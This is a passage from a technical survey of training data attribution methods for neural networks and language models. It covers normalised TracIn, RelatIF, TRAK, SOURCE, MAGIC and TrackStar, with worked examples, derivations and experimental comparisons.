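Normalising the test gradient changes how much each checkpoint contributes to the sum over checkpoints, but it does not affect the ranking at a single checkpoint. The test gradient is usually longest early in training, or when the network's current prediction differs from its final one. Without normalisation, one such checkpoint can dominate the sum.

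Plain TracIn's scores also depend heavily on when the engineer measures the gradients. In the MNIST test, the median loss of the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude within the third epoch, so the version of TracIn that counts an example only when it appears in a batch gave similar zeros very different scores. Scoring every example at every checkpoint avoided this problem and produced better rankings.

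In single precision, a computed probability rounds to exactly 1 when the logit is above about 17. Calculating the slope as p − 1 then gives zero, which leaves no gradient to normalise. For a two-class classifier, it is safer to compute the gradient of the logit directly, normalise it and then apply the sign.

When the whole gradient is normalised by a single length, a few layers can also dominate it and obscure the others. In an attack on a ResNet9, the first convolutional layer and the final layer contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the gradient's length. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore tried normalising each layer separately, so that every layer carries the same weight.

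They also tested normalisation on ordinary data. They pretrained a ResNet9 on eight CIFAR-10 classes and fine-tuned it on the other two. For a test image that the network sometimes misclassified, they removed the highest-ranked training images, fine-tuned 20 new models and counted how many got the test image wrong. Averaged over five pairs of classes, normalised scores did at least as well as the original scores at every removal percentage. Normalising by layer worked best except when they removed a large share of the data.

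Park and colleagues, however, found that GAS generally performed no differently from TracIn on the linear datamodelling score. That score tests the combined effect of many ordinary examples, whereas Hammoudeh and Lowd removed only the top-ranked examples. Normalising may therefore help find the most important group without making the other scores more accurate.

### RelatIF

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, normalise influence functions for a different reason. They noticed that influence functions often explain many different predictions with the same few outliers or mislabelled examples. These examples have large loss gradients, so changing their weights changes the whole model. RelatIF identifies the example that can change the test loss most for a given amount of change to the model.

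Let gᵢ be the example's loss gradient, g the test loss gradient and H the Hessian of the training loss. To first order, raising the example's weight by ε changes the parameters by −εH⁻¹gᵢ and the test loss by −εIᵢ, where

Iᵢ = gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ

is the ordinary influence. If the parameters may move a distance of at most δ, then ε can be at most δ/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. The change in test loss is proportional to ε, so its largest possible size is δ|Iᵢ|/‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖. Since δ is the same for every example, dropping it does not affect the ranking, and the score is

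Iᵢ / ‖H⁻¹gᵢ‖

This ranks the examples by the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change that each example causes.

Barshan and colleagues also derive a version that limits the expected squared change in loss over labels drawn from the model. It replaces H with the Fisher matrix F and gives

gᵀF⁻¹gᵢ / √(gᵢᵀF⁻¹gᵢ)

The expression under the root is the example's influence on its own loss. In a two-class classifier, the slope 1 − p appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator of both versions, so it cancels.

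The choice of divisor matters when curvature differs between directions. Suppose H and F both have curvature 1 along one axis and 0.01 along the other, and the test gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has loss gradient (1, 0) and example B has (0, 1).

| Score | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 1 | 10 |
| Influence divided by length of loss gradient (Hammoudeh and Lowd) | 1 | 10 |
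| RelatIF with limit on parameter change | 1 | 0.1 |
| RelatIF with limit on loss change | 1 | 1 |

B ranks first if the engineer divides each score by the length of the loss gradient. But it ranks last under the limit on parameter change, because reweighting B moves the parameters 100 times as far as reweighting A.

Barshan and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They collected the five most helpful training images for each test image, removed repeats and averaged the probabilities the model gave to their labels.

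| Method | MNIST: distinct images | MNIST: mean label probability | CIFAR-10: distinct images | CIFAR-10: mean label probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 4,984 | 0.268 | 4,869 | 0.511 |
| RelatIF, parameter limit | 29,317 | 0.922 | 26,381 | 0.910 |
| RelatIF, loss limit | 30,431 | 0.930 | 26,550 | 0.920 |

RelatIF selected five to six times as many different images as influence functions did, and the models fitted those images much better. In a test on surnames, a network classified "Vasyukov" as Russian. For this prediction, influence functions returned six Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese, while RelatIF returned six Russian names ending in "kov".

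To check whether these examples matter, Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training image for each of 100 MNIST test images and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the images ranked highest by influence functions raised the test loss by 0.0106 on average, compared with 0.0084 and 0.0086 for the two versions of RelatIF. The standard errors were between 0.002 and 0.003, so the results do not clearly show a difference in loss between the methods. But removing the images ranked highest by RelatIF moved the parameters about a tenth as far as removing those ranked highest by influence functions.

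The retraining experiment shows that RelatIF can find examples with a similar effect on one prediction and much less effect on the rest of the model. However, that experiment used a simple logistic regression, and the CIFAR-10 network had 24,234 parameters for 50,000 training images and a test accuracy of 73%, so neither experiment shows how RelatIF performs near interpolation.

### What normalising discards

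A normalised score does not measure the size of a training example's effect on the output. A cosine of 0.9 does not mean that removing the example would change the output by 0.9, and a sum of cosines does not predict the effect of removing a group of examples. To find out whether a removal would flip a prediction, an engineer has to use another method or retrain the network.

Normalising also removes a real difference between examples that a prediction depends on and redundant examples. In the earlier two-point example, the second training example has a kernel value of 0.6 with the test input, and removing it changes the prediction by 0.4. The first of the near-duplicates has the same kernel value, but removing it changes the prediction by only 0.053. If the test gradients have equal length, normalised TracIn gives the two examples scores of the same size at every checkpoint, because it compares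 each training example only with the test input and not with the other training examples.

Methods that use the inverse Hessian keep some of this information. Suppose a training set contains 100 copies of an example instead of one, and the classifier gives them all the same label probability. If no other example affects the curvature in their direction, the copies make it 100 times larger, and each copy has 100 times less influence than the example would have if it appeared once. Dividing the influence by the length of the loss gradient preserves this factor of 100. RelatIF with a limit on loss change reduces it to 10, and RelatIF with a limit on parameter change removes it.

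Large residuals can also help an engineer find mislabelled data, because the high-loss examples that RelatIF ranks lower may be the ones to inspect. Barshan and colleagues suggest looking at both rankings when a dataset may contain errors.

### TRAK step by step

TRAK, by Park and colleagues, approximates the network with a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's output gradients. It keeps the slope of the loss but applies it to this simpler model instead of the full network.

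1. **Choose the output.** For an example whose label has softmax probability p, TRAK uses the log-odds f = ln(p/(1 − p)). The cross-entropy loss −ln p then equals ln(1 + e^(−f)), the two-class logistic loss. This turns a problem with many classes into one logistic regression. Comparing every pair of classes on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, would involve about a million separate problems.

2. **Take the gradients.** The engineer computes the gradient of f at the trained parameters for every training example and the test input. TRAK treats f as linear in the parameters around that point, with a fixed offset for each example so that the linear model reproduces the network's current outputs.

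3. **Project them at random.** Multiplying each gradient by the same random matrix shortens it to k numbers and approximately preserves inner products. Park and colleagues used k = 20,000 for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet. Storing the matrix for a network with 300 million parameters would take over a terabyte even at k = 1,024, so their software generates the entries when it needs them.

4. **Estimate the effect of leaving out each example.** Let φᵢ be the projected gradient of training example i, φ that of the test input, and Φ the matrix whose rows are the φᵢ. One Newton step of the logistic regression without example i gives

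   φᵀ(ΦᵀRΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ) / (1 − hᵢ)

   where R is a diagonal matrix with entries pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and hᵢ is the leverage. The result is the output with the example minus the output without it, so its sign is the reverse of the removal effect. Park and colleagues found that R and the denominator made little difference to their results, and TRAK omits both:

   φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

5. **Average over models.** The engineer trains several models on random subsets of the data and repeats steps 2 to 4 for each. TRAK averages the factor 1 − pᵢ and the rest of the formula separately, and then multiplies the two averages. An optional last operation sets small scores to zero, which helped only on the tasks with more than two classes.

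Park and colleagues compared TRAK with other methods on image and text classifiers. TRAK's linear datamodelling scores were similar to those of datamodels, which fit attribution scores to the outputs of many retrained models. On average, TRAK needed less than a hundredth as much computation as datamodels.

### TRAK as p approaches 1

The full leave-one-out formula contains 1 − p in both the slope and the curvature. If every training example has the same p, R is p(1 − p) times the identity matrix, so the two 1 − p terms cancel and leave a factor of 1/p before the leverage correction. TRAK omits R, so the 1 − p in the slope remains. At p = 0.999, this makes TRAK's scores about 1,000 times smaller than those of the full formula, even before the leverage correction.

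The factor 1 − p can change the ranking of training examples unless it is the same for all of them. It is 1,000 times larger for an example with p = 0.9 than for one with p = 0.9999, so TRAK with a single model penalises low-loss examples. Restoring R can help only if any damping remains small compared with the eigenvalues of ΦᵀRΦ, which also shrink as confidence grows.

Averaging over models can restore much of the missing information. TRAK trains each model on a random subset of the data but computes 1 − p for every training example, including those outside the subset. Suppose each subset contains half of the data, and models give an example's label a probability of 0.999 when they train on it but only 0.6 when they do not. The example's average 1 − p is about 0.2, the mean of 0.001 and 0.4. A redundant example, whose label gets a probability of 0.999 in both cases, averages 0.001, which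 is about 200 times smaller.

For this reason, an engineer using TRAK on a confident classifier should train each model on a different subset of the data instead of the full dataset. With only a few models, some examples may appear in every subset and never get a held-out probability. For example, if five models are each trained on a random half of 50,000 examples, on average about 3% of the examples, or roughly 1,560, would appear in all five subsets.

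The projection also affects how closely TRAK's logistic regression can fit the data. If k is smaller than the number of training examples and ΦᵀRΦ is invertible, the leverages add up to k. With k = 20,000 and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the average leverage is 0.4, although the full network may be able to interpolate. This may be one reason omitting the denominator had little effect. It also means the projected model cannot reproduce the high leverage that makes removal effects large near interpolation.

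Park and colleagues did not directly test TRAK at very high confidence. For example, they trained their ImageNet networks for only 15 epochs and used label smoothing of 0.05. This smoothing keeps 1 − p near 0.05 even when the network fits the smoothed targets perfectly.

### A theory of TRAK's errors

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou et al., 2026) analyses how much error each approximation adds. It uses the full leave-one-out formula, with R and the denominator, to compare two extreme cases. The test point is either identical to a training example (the related case) or independent of all the training data (the unrelated case).

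Let n be the number of training examples and B the length of the parameter vector that generated the data. Ignoring constants and slowly growing factors, Tong and colleagues prove that the true removal effect is of order B²/n in the related case and at most of order B/n in the unrelated case. If B is 100, removing the identical example can therefore have about 100 times as much effect as removing an unrelated one.

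The approximations change these values in different ways:

- **Linearising the network** can add an error as large as the effect itself. It still leaves related examples with much larger scores than unrelated ones.
- **The one-step leave-one-out estimate** adds an error smaller than the effect by a factor of about √n. With 10,000 examples, that is about 1% of the effect.
- **Random projection** multiplies scores by about k/d in the related case but only by √(k/d) in the unrelated case.

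Projection therefore shrinks the largest scores most. Keeping 1% of the dimensions makes related scores about 100 times smaller and unrelated scores about 10 times smaller, so the ratio between them falls by a factor of 10. To keep the two groups distinguishable, k must be much larger than d/B².

Tong and colleagues tested this on a three-class model with 200 parameters. The table gives the ratio of the related group's 5th percentile score to the unrelated group's 95th percentile score. A ratio below 1 means that some unrelated examples score higher than some related ones.

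| Stage | Related: 5th percentile | Unrelated: 95th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Linearised | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| One-step leave-one-out | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

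Linearisation made the values in the table 60% to 80% too large but mostly preserved the separation. The leave-one-out estimate made almost no difference. The ranking became unreliable when the projection kept a quarter of the dimensions or fewer. Tong and colleagues report the same general pattern on CIFAR-10.

Averaging complete scores over M models with independent projections relaxes the requirement to Mk being much larger than d/B². Each of ten models could then use roughly a tenth as many dimensions. TRAK instead averages the two factors separately, which can leave an error that does not disappear with more models, although Tong and colleagues argue that this error should not destroy the separation.

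B is unknown for a real network, so an engineer cannot choose k directly from the condition. In practice, they can increase k, choose the damping again and check whether the top-ranked examples stay the same.

Tong and colleagues' main theorems require fewer parameters than training examples. Their neural network example has one hidden layer and a training set much larger than the square of the layer's width. They outline a version with weight decay for networks with more parameters than examples, but do not prove the full results for it.

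High confidence also violates the proofs' requirement that the curvature p(1 − p) stay above a fixed positive value. Tong and colleagues justify this requirement for logistic regression by assuming bounded logits. Without weight decay, the logits in a separable problem are unbounded, so the finding that the one-step estimate adds little error does not carry over to an overparameterised classifier near interpolation.

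## Differentiating through the training run

Each example's weight in the loss affects a trained network's output through every step of training. Unrolled differentiation, or unrolling, treats the whole run as one function of these example weights and computes its derivative. The derivative includes the effect of each update on later updates, which a sum of contributions over the training path leaves out. Unrolling also does not require the network to converge. But the derivative describes a small change in an example's weight, which can have far less effect than removing the example when the network fits its training data almost exactly.

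### Two gradient steps

Take a model with one parameter θ, whose output is θ for every input. Training starts at θ = 0 and takes two steps of size 0.5 under squared loss, one on example A with label 1 and then one on example B with label 2. If A's loss has weight q, the steps give

θ₁ = 0.5q

θ₂ = θ₁ + 0.5(2 − θ₁) = 1 + 0.25q

With q = 1, the step on A moves the parameter by 0.5 and the step on B moves it by 0.75, so training ends at 1.25. Without A, the step on B starts from 0 instead of 0.5, has a larger residual and moves the parameter by 1, so training ends at 1. The derivative of θ₂ with respect to q is 0.25, which gives the correct removal effect of −0.25. Subtracting only A's own step from 1.25 would give 0.75, because it ignores how A changes the step on B.

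The step on B halves any change made by the step on A. In general, a step of size η on a loss with Hessian H multiplies an earlier parameter change by I − ηH. Unrolling applies these factors to every gradient of example i and adds up the results:

dθ_T/dqᵢ = −Σₖ ηₖ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₖ₊₁Hₖ₊₁) ∇ℓᵢ(θₖ)

The sum covers the steps whose batch includes example i. If training averages the loss over batches of B examples, each term has an extra factor of 1/B. The estimated effect of removing example i on the test output is minus the inner product of this derivative and the test output's gradient.

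We can compute the derivative forwards or backwards through training. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* carries it forward, multiplying it by I − ηH at each step and adding the example's new gradient. This takes little memory, and one pass gives the effect of one training example on every output. Working backwards from one output gives the effect of every training example on that output, but it needs the parameters from every step in reverse order. According to *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024), storing them all is so demanding that the largest network to which anyone had applied exact unrolling may have had 300,000 parameters.

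### SOURCE

Bae and colleagues' method, SOURCE, needs only a few checkpoints. It divides training into segments and assumes that, within each segment, the Hessians and gradients vary independently around fixed averages. It estimates those averages from the checkpoints. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that these assumptions make it possible to factor out the products that the terms share.

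Suppose a segment has m steps of size η. In a direction with curvature σ, the segment multiplies earlier parameter changes by about e^(−ηmσ). Training therefore erases early changes quickly where curvature is high and preserves them where it is low. A constant gradient during the segment adds a change equal to that gradient times

(1 − e^(−ηmσ)) / σ

The table compares this multiplier with the inverses used in influence functions, for 100 steps of size 0.1.

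| Curvature σ | SOURCE | Inverse with damping of 0.1 | Inverse without damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 1,000 |

With one segment, SOURCE is close to a damped influence function, except that it averages gradients and curvature over training instead of using only their final values. The damping value is 1/(ηm), so training twice as long would halve it.

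Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters, usually with six checkpoints and three segments. The tasks included regression on tabular data, image and text classification, and language modelling with GPT-2. The table gives linear datamodelling scores for a three-layer network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing. Each retraining used half of the data.

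| Method | Score from one model | Score from ten models |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Hydra | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SOURCE with averaged parameters | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Hydra is a version of unrolling that sets every Hessian to zero, so it ignores how early updates change later ones. Its low score suggests this effect matters a lot.

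With scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE ranked first on every task except CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, removing the images SOURCE ranked highest and retraining still flipped more test predictions than removing those chosen by the other methods. The correlations dropped sharply for every method when the retrainings left out only one example, at least partly because noise between runs hides such small effects.

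SOURCE had a clearer advantage when training stopped early or had several stages. When Bae and colleagues trained for only three epochs on two datasets with 30% of the labels or target values corrupted, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another test, they trained a network on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees. Unlike influence functions, SOURCE can treat the stages separately, estimating the effect of a first-stage image by multiplying its effect in that stage by the shrinkage that the second stage causes.

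With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC. Averaging the parameters within each of three segments reduces this to about three times but lowers the scores somewhat. SOURCE also requires the learning rates and the number of steps. For training with momentum of 0.9, Bae and colleagues multiply the learning rate by 10 because each gradient continues to affect later steps.

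### MAGIC

*MAGIC* computes the exact derivative for a training run that the engineer can repeat step for step. The starting parameters and batch order stay fixed, so only the example weights can change the result. Removing an example means setting its weight to zero while keeping the batches the same.

The method works backwards from one test output. It keeps a small number of intermediate states and recomputes the others as needed, so memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, processing one test output takes three to five times as much computation as training the network.

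The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only slightly. Many standard procedures are not smooth, so an engineer may have to modify them, for example by adding a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update. Another option is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then omit the effect of the data in those steps.

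The table gives linear datamodelling scores for removing small random subsets of the training data (1% for ResNet-9 and Gemma-2B). The baselines are TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC. Training for Gemma-2B used LoRA, which adjusts only small matrices added to the model.

| Network | Training data | Test examples | MAGIC | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 50 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
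| GPT-2 | 4,608 WikiText passages | 50 | near 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B | about 300,000 instructions and answers | 32 | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC's predictions were almost exactly the right size, while the baselines' predictions were so far off that they had to be rescaled to fit on the same plots. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of training data removed grew towards 20%, as expected from a linear estimate.

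The comparison favours MAGIC in one respect, because retraining repeated the original run's starting parameters and batch order, which MAGIC uses and the baselines do not. TRAK and influence functions are designed to predict average behaviour over many runs, so their low scores here are partly due to this different target. An engineer who wants the average can apply MAGIC to several runs and average the results.

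The computation MAGIC needs grows with the number of test outputs. Explaining 50 CIFAR-10 predictions takes as much computation as 150 to 250 training runs. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single prediction, but their running time hardly increases with more predictions, so they become faster than MAGIC somewhere between 20 and 100 predictions.

### Predicting complete removal when the loss is near zero

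An exact derivative can still be a poor estimate of the removal effect. In the earlier two-point example, with labels 1 and −1 and a learning rate of 0.1, we can compare the derivative after any number of steps with the actual change from retraining for as many steps without the first example.

| Steps | Residual of first example | Removal effect estimated from exact derivative | True removal effect |
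|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.95 | −0.080 | −0.080 |
| 10 | −0.60 | −0.344 | −0.551 |
| 50 | −0.077 | −0.094 | −0.966 |
| 100 | −0.0059 | −0.010 | −0.998 |
| 200 | −0.00004 | −0.0001 | −1.000 |

After 50 steps the residual still has a magnitude of 0.077, but the estimate is already only a tenth of the true effect. Lowering a training example's weight while keeping it positive only delays the fit, so the derivative goes to zero as the fit becomes exact. However, the prediction jumps when the weight reaches zero.

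SOURCE can give a larger estimate than the exact derivative because it averages over early gradients. For example, a model might be trained on a single example with label 1 and a kernel value of 1 with itself, starting from an output of zero and taking very small steps until the residual is 0.00005 in size. Removing the example changes the output at its own input by almost exactly 1. The exact derivative is 0.0005, while SOURCE gives 0.10 with one segment and 0.0011 with three. More segments bring SOURCE closer to the derivative but further from the removal effect. The larger value with one segment comes from an approximation error, so it can't be relied on to correct the derivative's underestimate of the removal effect.

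MAGIC's experiments test complete removal by setting the weights of whole groups of training examples to zero. The ResNet-9 results are strong evidence that the derivative can predict the effect of removing 500 random images from a network trained for 12 epochs with weight decay. But the paper does not report the networks' final training losses, so the results do not show how well the method works near interpolation. The accurate predictions suggest that most of the removed images either still had substantial residuals or had low leverage because similar images remained.

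Random removal is also a weak test for rare images with high leverage. If each subset leaves out 1% of the data, a particular image is missing from only about one subset in 100. If an attribution method ranks the other 99 subsets correctly but puts that one 50 places too low, the rank correlation is still about 0.985. SOURCE's removal tests target the top-ranked images, but they count flipped predictions and do not compare the predicted and actual sizes of the changes.

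If the run is repeatable, the engineer can check a few important examples one at a time by setting an example's weight to zero and training again from the same starting parameters with the same batches. Each retraining gives the exact effect of removing that example from that run and takes less computation than one application of MAGIC.

### Shifts in the distribution of trained models

Removing an example can change how much a prediction varies between training runs, even if the average prediction stays nearly the same. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore compares the distribution of outputs with and without the example. The difference can be measured by the change in mean or variance, or by the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to move to match the other.

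In a one-dimensional regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution of outputs across training runs shifted their mean only modestly but made them vary much more between runs. Removing a different example changed the mean the most. An engineer could use scores that measure each example's effect on the distribution to find data that make a model's predictions more or less repeatable.

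The engineer estimates the new distribution without retraining on the reduced data by training several networks on the full dataset and using unrolling to adjust each one for the removal. For a network trained to predict concrete strength, the adjusted outputs were closer than the original outputs to those of retrained networks.

The usual derivation of influence functions assumes a convex loss, but the framework also gives them an interpretation that does not. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* proves, under other assumptions, that influence functions approximate the distribution that unrolling approaches as training continues. Under this interpretation, they estimate how slightly changing an example's weight shifts the distribution of models after long training. This helps explain why they can work in networks with many minima, but it does not make them accurate at predicting the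 effect of removing an example completely.

In the two-point example, suppose the starting parameters are independent standard normal draws and the test input has a kernel value of 1 with itself. When the model fits both labels exactly, its predictions at the test input have a mean of 0.4 and a variance of 0.31 across runs. Without the first example, the mean is −0.6 and the variance is 0.64. Yet in every run the derivative with respect to the first example's weight is zero, so unrolling would predict no change in the mean or the variance.

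### When only the final model is available

Unrolling requires the training code or at least some checkpoints. People who download a model often have only its final parameters and sometimes the training data. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that attribution should then measure how sensitive the final model is to each example, since nobody can measure what the example contributed during training.

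Their standard for measuring this is further training. The engineer trains two copies of the final model further, one on the full dataset and one without example i, and subtracts the first copy's output from the second's. Comparing the two removes the effect of extra training on a model that had not converged. Repeating both runs with different batch orders and averaging the differences reduces noise.

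Many gradient-based methods approximate this difference for small parameter changes. A linear approximation of the loss around the final parameters gives a result proportional to the inner product of the test and training gradients, which is TracIn with only the last checkpoint. Including the curvature gives a damped influence function. For a model that has not converged, Wei and colleagues derive a further correction that evaluates the training gradient at the parameters reached after more training on the full dataset. Like earlier methods, their main experiments omit this correction.

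Wei and colleagues compared eight methods against further training on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and a set of film-review sentences. The models were small fully connected networks, a ResNet-9 and BERT. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time and averaged the results over 100 batch orders. They measured agreement by the cosine similarity between the estimated and actual effects, which does not depend on their overall scale.

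The inner product of gradients was among the most accurate methods at first, but it became less accurate as training continued. The accuracy of influence functions computed with two standard iterative solvers was steadier and sometimes improved, but it never matched the first-order methods' peak accuracy in the amount of training tested. DataInf, a faster method designed to include curvature, behaved almost exactly like the plain inner product. All the methods were much less accurate on the images and text than on the tabular data.

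Influence functions appear to do worse in these results than in the earlier comparison with the proximal Bregman response function, where the correlations were 0.81 to 0.99. The targets differ, because the proximal Bregman response function penalises movement away from the trained parameters, while further training uses the ordinary loss. Wei and colleagues consider further training the more general standard and say the earlier target was chosen to be close to influence functions.

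Averaging over batch orders improved the agreement, and most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 orders. The choice of method depends on the amount of further training, and the right amount is still an open question. The inner product suits a short continuation, while influence functions may be more useful for a longer one.

Further training cannot substitute for retraining when the model fits its training data exactly. Removing a training point and continuing to train leaves such a model unchanged, as in the unpenalised two-point example.

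## Language models, whose training loss usually stays above zero

A language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the text before it. Pretraining covers billions of tokens but usually includes each passage only once or twice, so the model's output on most training tokens stays far from the label. Gradient-based scores for these tokens therefore do not shrink to zero as they do near interpolation, but formulas that substitute labels for outputs no longer work. The main exceptions are memorised passages and small fine-tuning datasets that the model trains on many times.

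### Why pretraining does not interpolate

The loss on a token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Suppose the same context appears ten times in the training text, followed by "Paris" six times and "Lyon" four times. No model can give both words a probability of 1, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.67, which the model reaches by giving "Paris" a probability of 0.6 and "Lyon" a probability of 0.4.

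Long contexts are mostly unique, so a large enough network could memorise what follows each one. Pretrained models have too few parameters and make too few passes over the data to do this. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model for two epochs on C4, a web corpus of 160 billion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the small Inception network that memorised random CIFAR-10 labels had 33 parameters per training image.

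The ratio of training tokens to parameters also limits average leverage. In a linear model, the leverages of all the training tokens add up to at most the number of parameters, so with 20 tokens per parameter the average is at most 0.05. If a linear approximation holds, the leverage correction that is so important near interpolation is small for a typical token, though a rare name can still have much higher leverage.

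Replacing a token's predicted probability with its label is inaccurate when the loss is well above zero. At a loss of 2, the probability is 0.135, so the error is 0.865. Pretraining usually stops on a fixed schedule rather than at a minimum, so the usual derivation of influence functions, which assumes a minimum, does not hold.

### Memorised tokens and how to find them

In fine-tuning on a small dataset, parameters outnumber training tokens, unlike in pretraining. For example, the 20-token answers to 1,000 questions contain 20,000 target tokens, so an 8-billion-parameter model has 400,000 parameters for each one. Repeated passes can bring the loss on these tokens close to zero, unless the same question appears with different answers. Any formula that expresses the fine-tuned model's outputs in terms of its training labels must then also include the pretrained model's outputs.

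Duplicates can have a similar effect in pretraining, even in a single epoch. Common Corpus is a large collection of openly licensed text whose creators reported negligible duplication. But when Sindlinger and colleagues removed repeated sentences from a 10-billion-token sample of it, only 48% of the sentences remained. The repeated text included boilerplate from patents and government filings.

An engineer should check the fit token by token, because the mean loss can be misleading. Suppose a model has memorised a 200-token passage but cannot predict how it starts. The first five tokens have a loss of 4 each and the other 195 have a loss of 0.001. The mean loss is 0.10, which would suggest that the model gives every token a probability of about 0.9, but it gives the first five about 0.02 and the rest about 0.999. If we add up how far each token's probability falls below 1, the first five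 account for 96% of the total. Unless the later tokens have much larger output gradients, the passage's loss gradient mostly reflects those five tokens.

The check should use the same tokenizer and context length as training and include only tokens that counted towards the loss, since fine-tuning often excludes the prompt from the loss. It also helps to compute the loss on similar text that the model did not train on. Some tokens are easy to predict in any text, so a low training loss suggests memorisation only if it is well below the loss on this other text.

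### EK-FAC influence functions and sampled labels

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applies the damped influence formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. This requires a compact version of the Gauss-Newton matrix. For a layer with input vector a and loss gradient s at its output, the gradient of the layer's weights is the outer product saᵀ. K-FAC assumes that a and s vary independently, which gives

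curvature of the layer ≈ A ⊗ S

where A is the average of aaᵀ, S is the average of ssᵀ, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of A by the whole matrix S. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full curvature matrix has 5.6 trillion entries, while A and S together have 10 million. EK-FAC keeps the eigenvectors of A ⊗ S but measures the curvature along each one again, which corrects some of the error from assuming independence.

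The method estimates the curvature using labels sampled from the model's own predictions. On ordinary pretraining text, these labels often differ from the actual tokens, so the estimate is much less noisy than it would be if the model fit its training data almost exactly.

EK-FAC influence functions estimate the proximal Bregman response function, so they do not assume that the model has converged or that it fits its training data closely. However, a training passage's score uses the loss gradient of its actual tokens, so memorised tokens contribute almost nothing to it.

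The experiments covered only some layers and searched only part of the pretraining corpus. Within those limits, influence was spread over many training sequences, which suggests that typical outputs do not come from memorising a few passages. The paper tests its approximation against the proximal Bregman response function but leaves open how well that function describes the effects of training.

### TrackStar and observed labels

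Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to search a whole pretraining corpus. For each training passage and each query, it works as follows:

1. Add up the loss gradients of the tokens. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
2. Divide each entry by the square root of the optimiser's running average of that entry's squared gradients.
3. Project the result onto 65,536 random directions.
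4. Multiply it by R^(−1/2), where R is the autocorrelation matrix of the projected gradients, an average of their outer products.
5. Divide the vector by its length.

The score is the inner product of the two resulting vectors, so it is a cosine. R mixes gradients from the training passages and the queries. Including the query gradients gives less weight to directions that all queries share, such as those produced by a common question template.

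R uses the observed tokens as labels, so it is a projected empirical Fisher matrix. It can approximate the Fisher matrix if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. In the "Paris" and "Lyon" example, a model that predicts 0.6 and 0.4 gives the Fisher matrix a factor of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The average empirical factor is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6², which is also 0.24. For a memorised token or any other closely fitted example, the empirical factor is far too small. TrackStar's curvature estimate therefore suits ordinary pretraining text better than memorised text.

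Dividing each passage's gradient by its norm removes differences in gradient size between passages, including those caused by the low-loss penalty. It does not change the relative contributions of tokens within a passage, so the five opening tokens still dominate the gradient in the memorised example.

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 factual queries, such as which country a college is in, and searched all 365 million C4 passages. One baseline was BM25, a standard search method that ranks passages by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. The table shows how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact, as judged by another language model. It also shows how much one more training step on a retrieved passage raised the probability of the correct answer, averaged over the top ten. Both gradient baselines include the optimiser's scaling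 but not R.

| Method | Queries with a passage stating the fact | Rise in answer probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gradient inner product | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |

Most of the improvement over the plain inner product came from dividing by length. Without this step, the top results were often long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

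BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages changed the model more. Poor choices by BM25 don't explain this difference, because in a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even the sentences known to state the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for TrackStar's choices. However, the test measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage, so a passage that taught the model a fact early in training could score low because the model already knows it.

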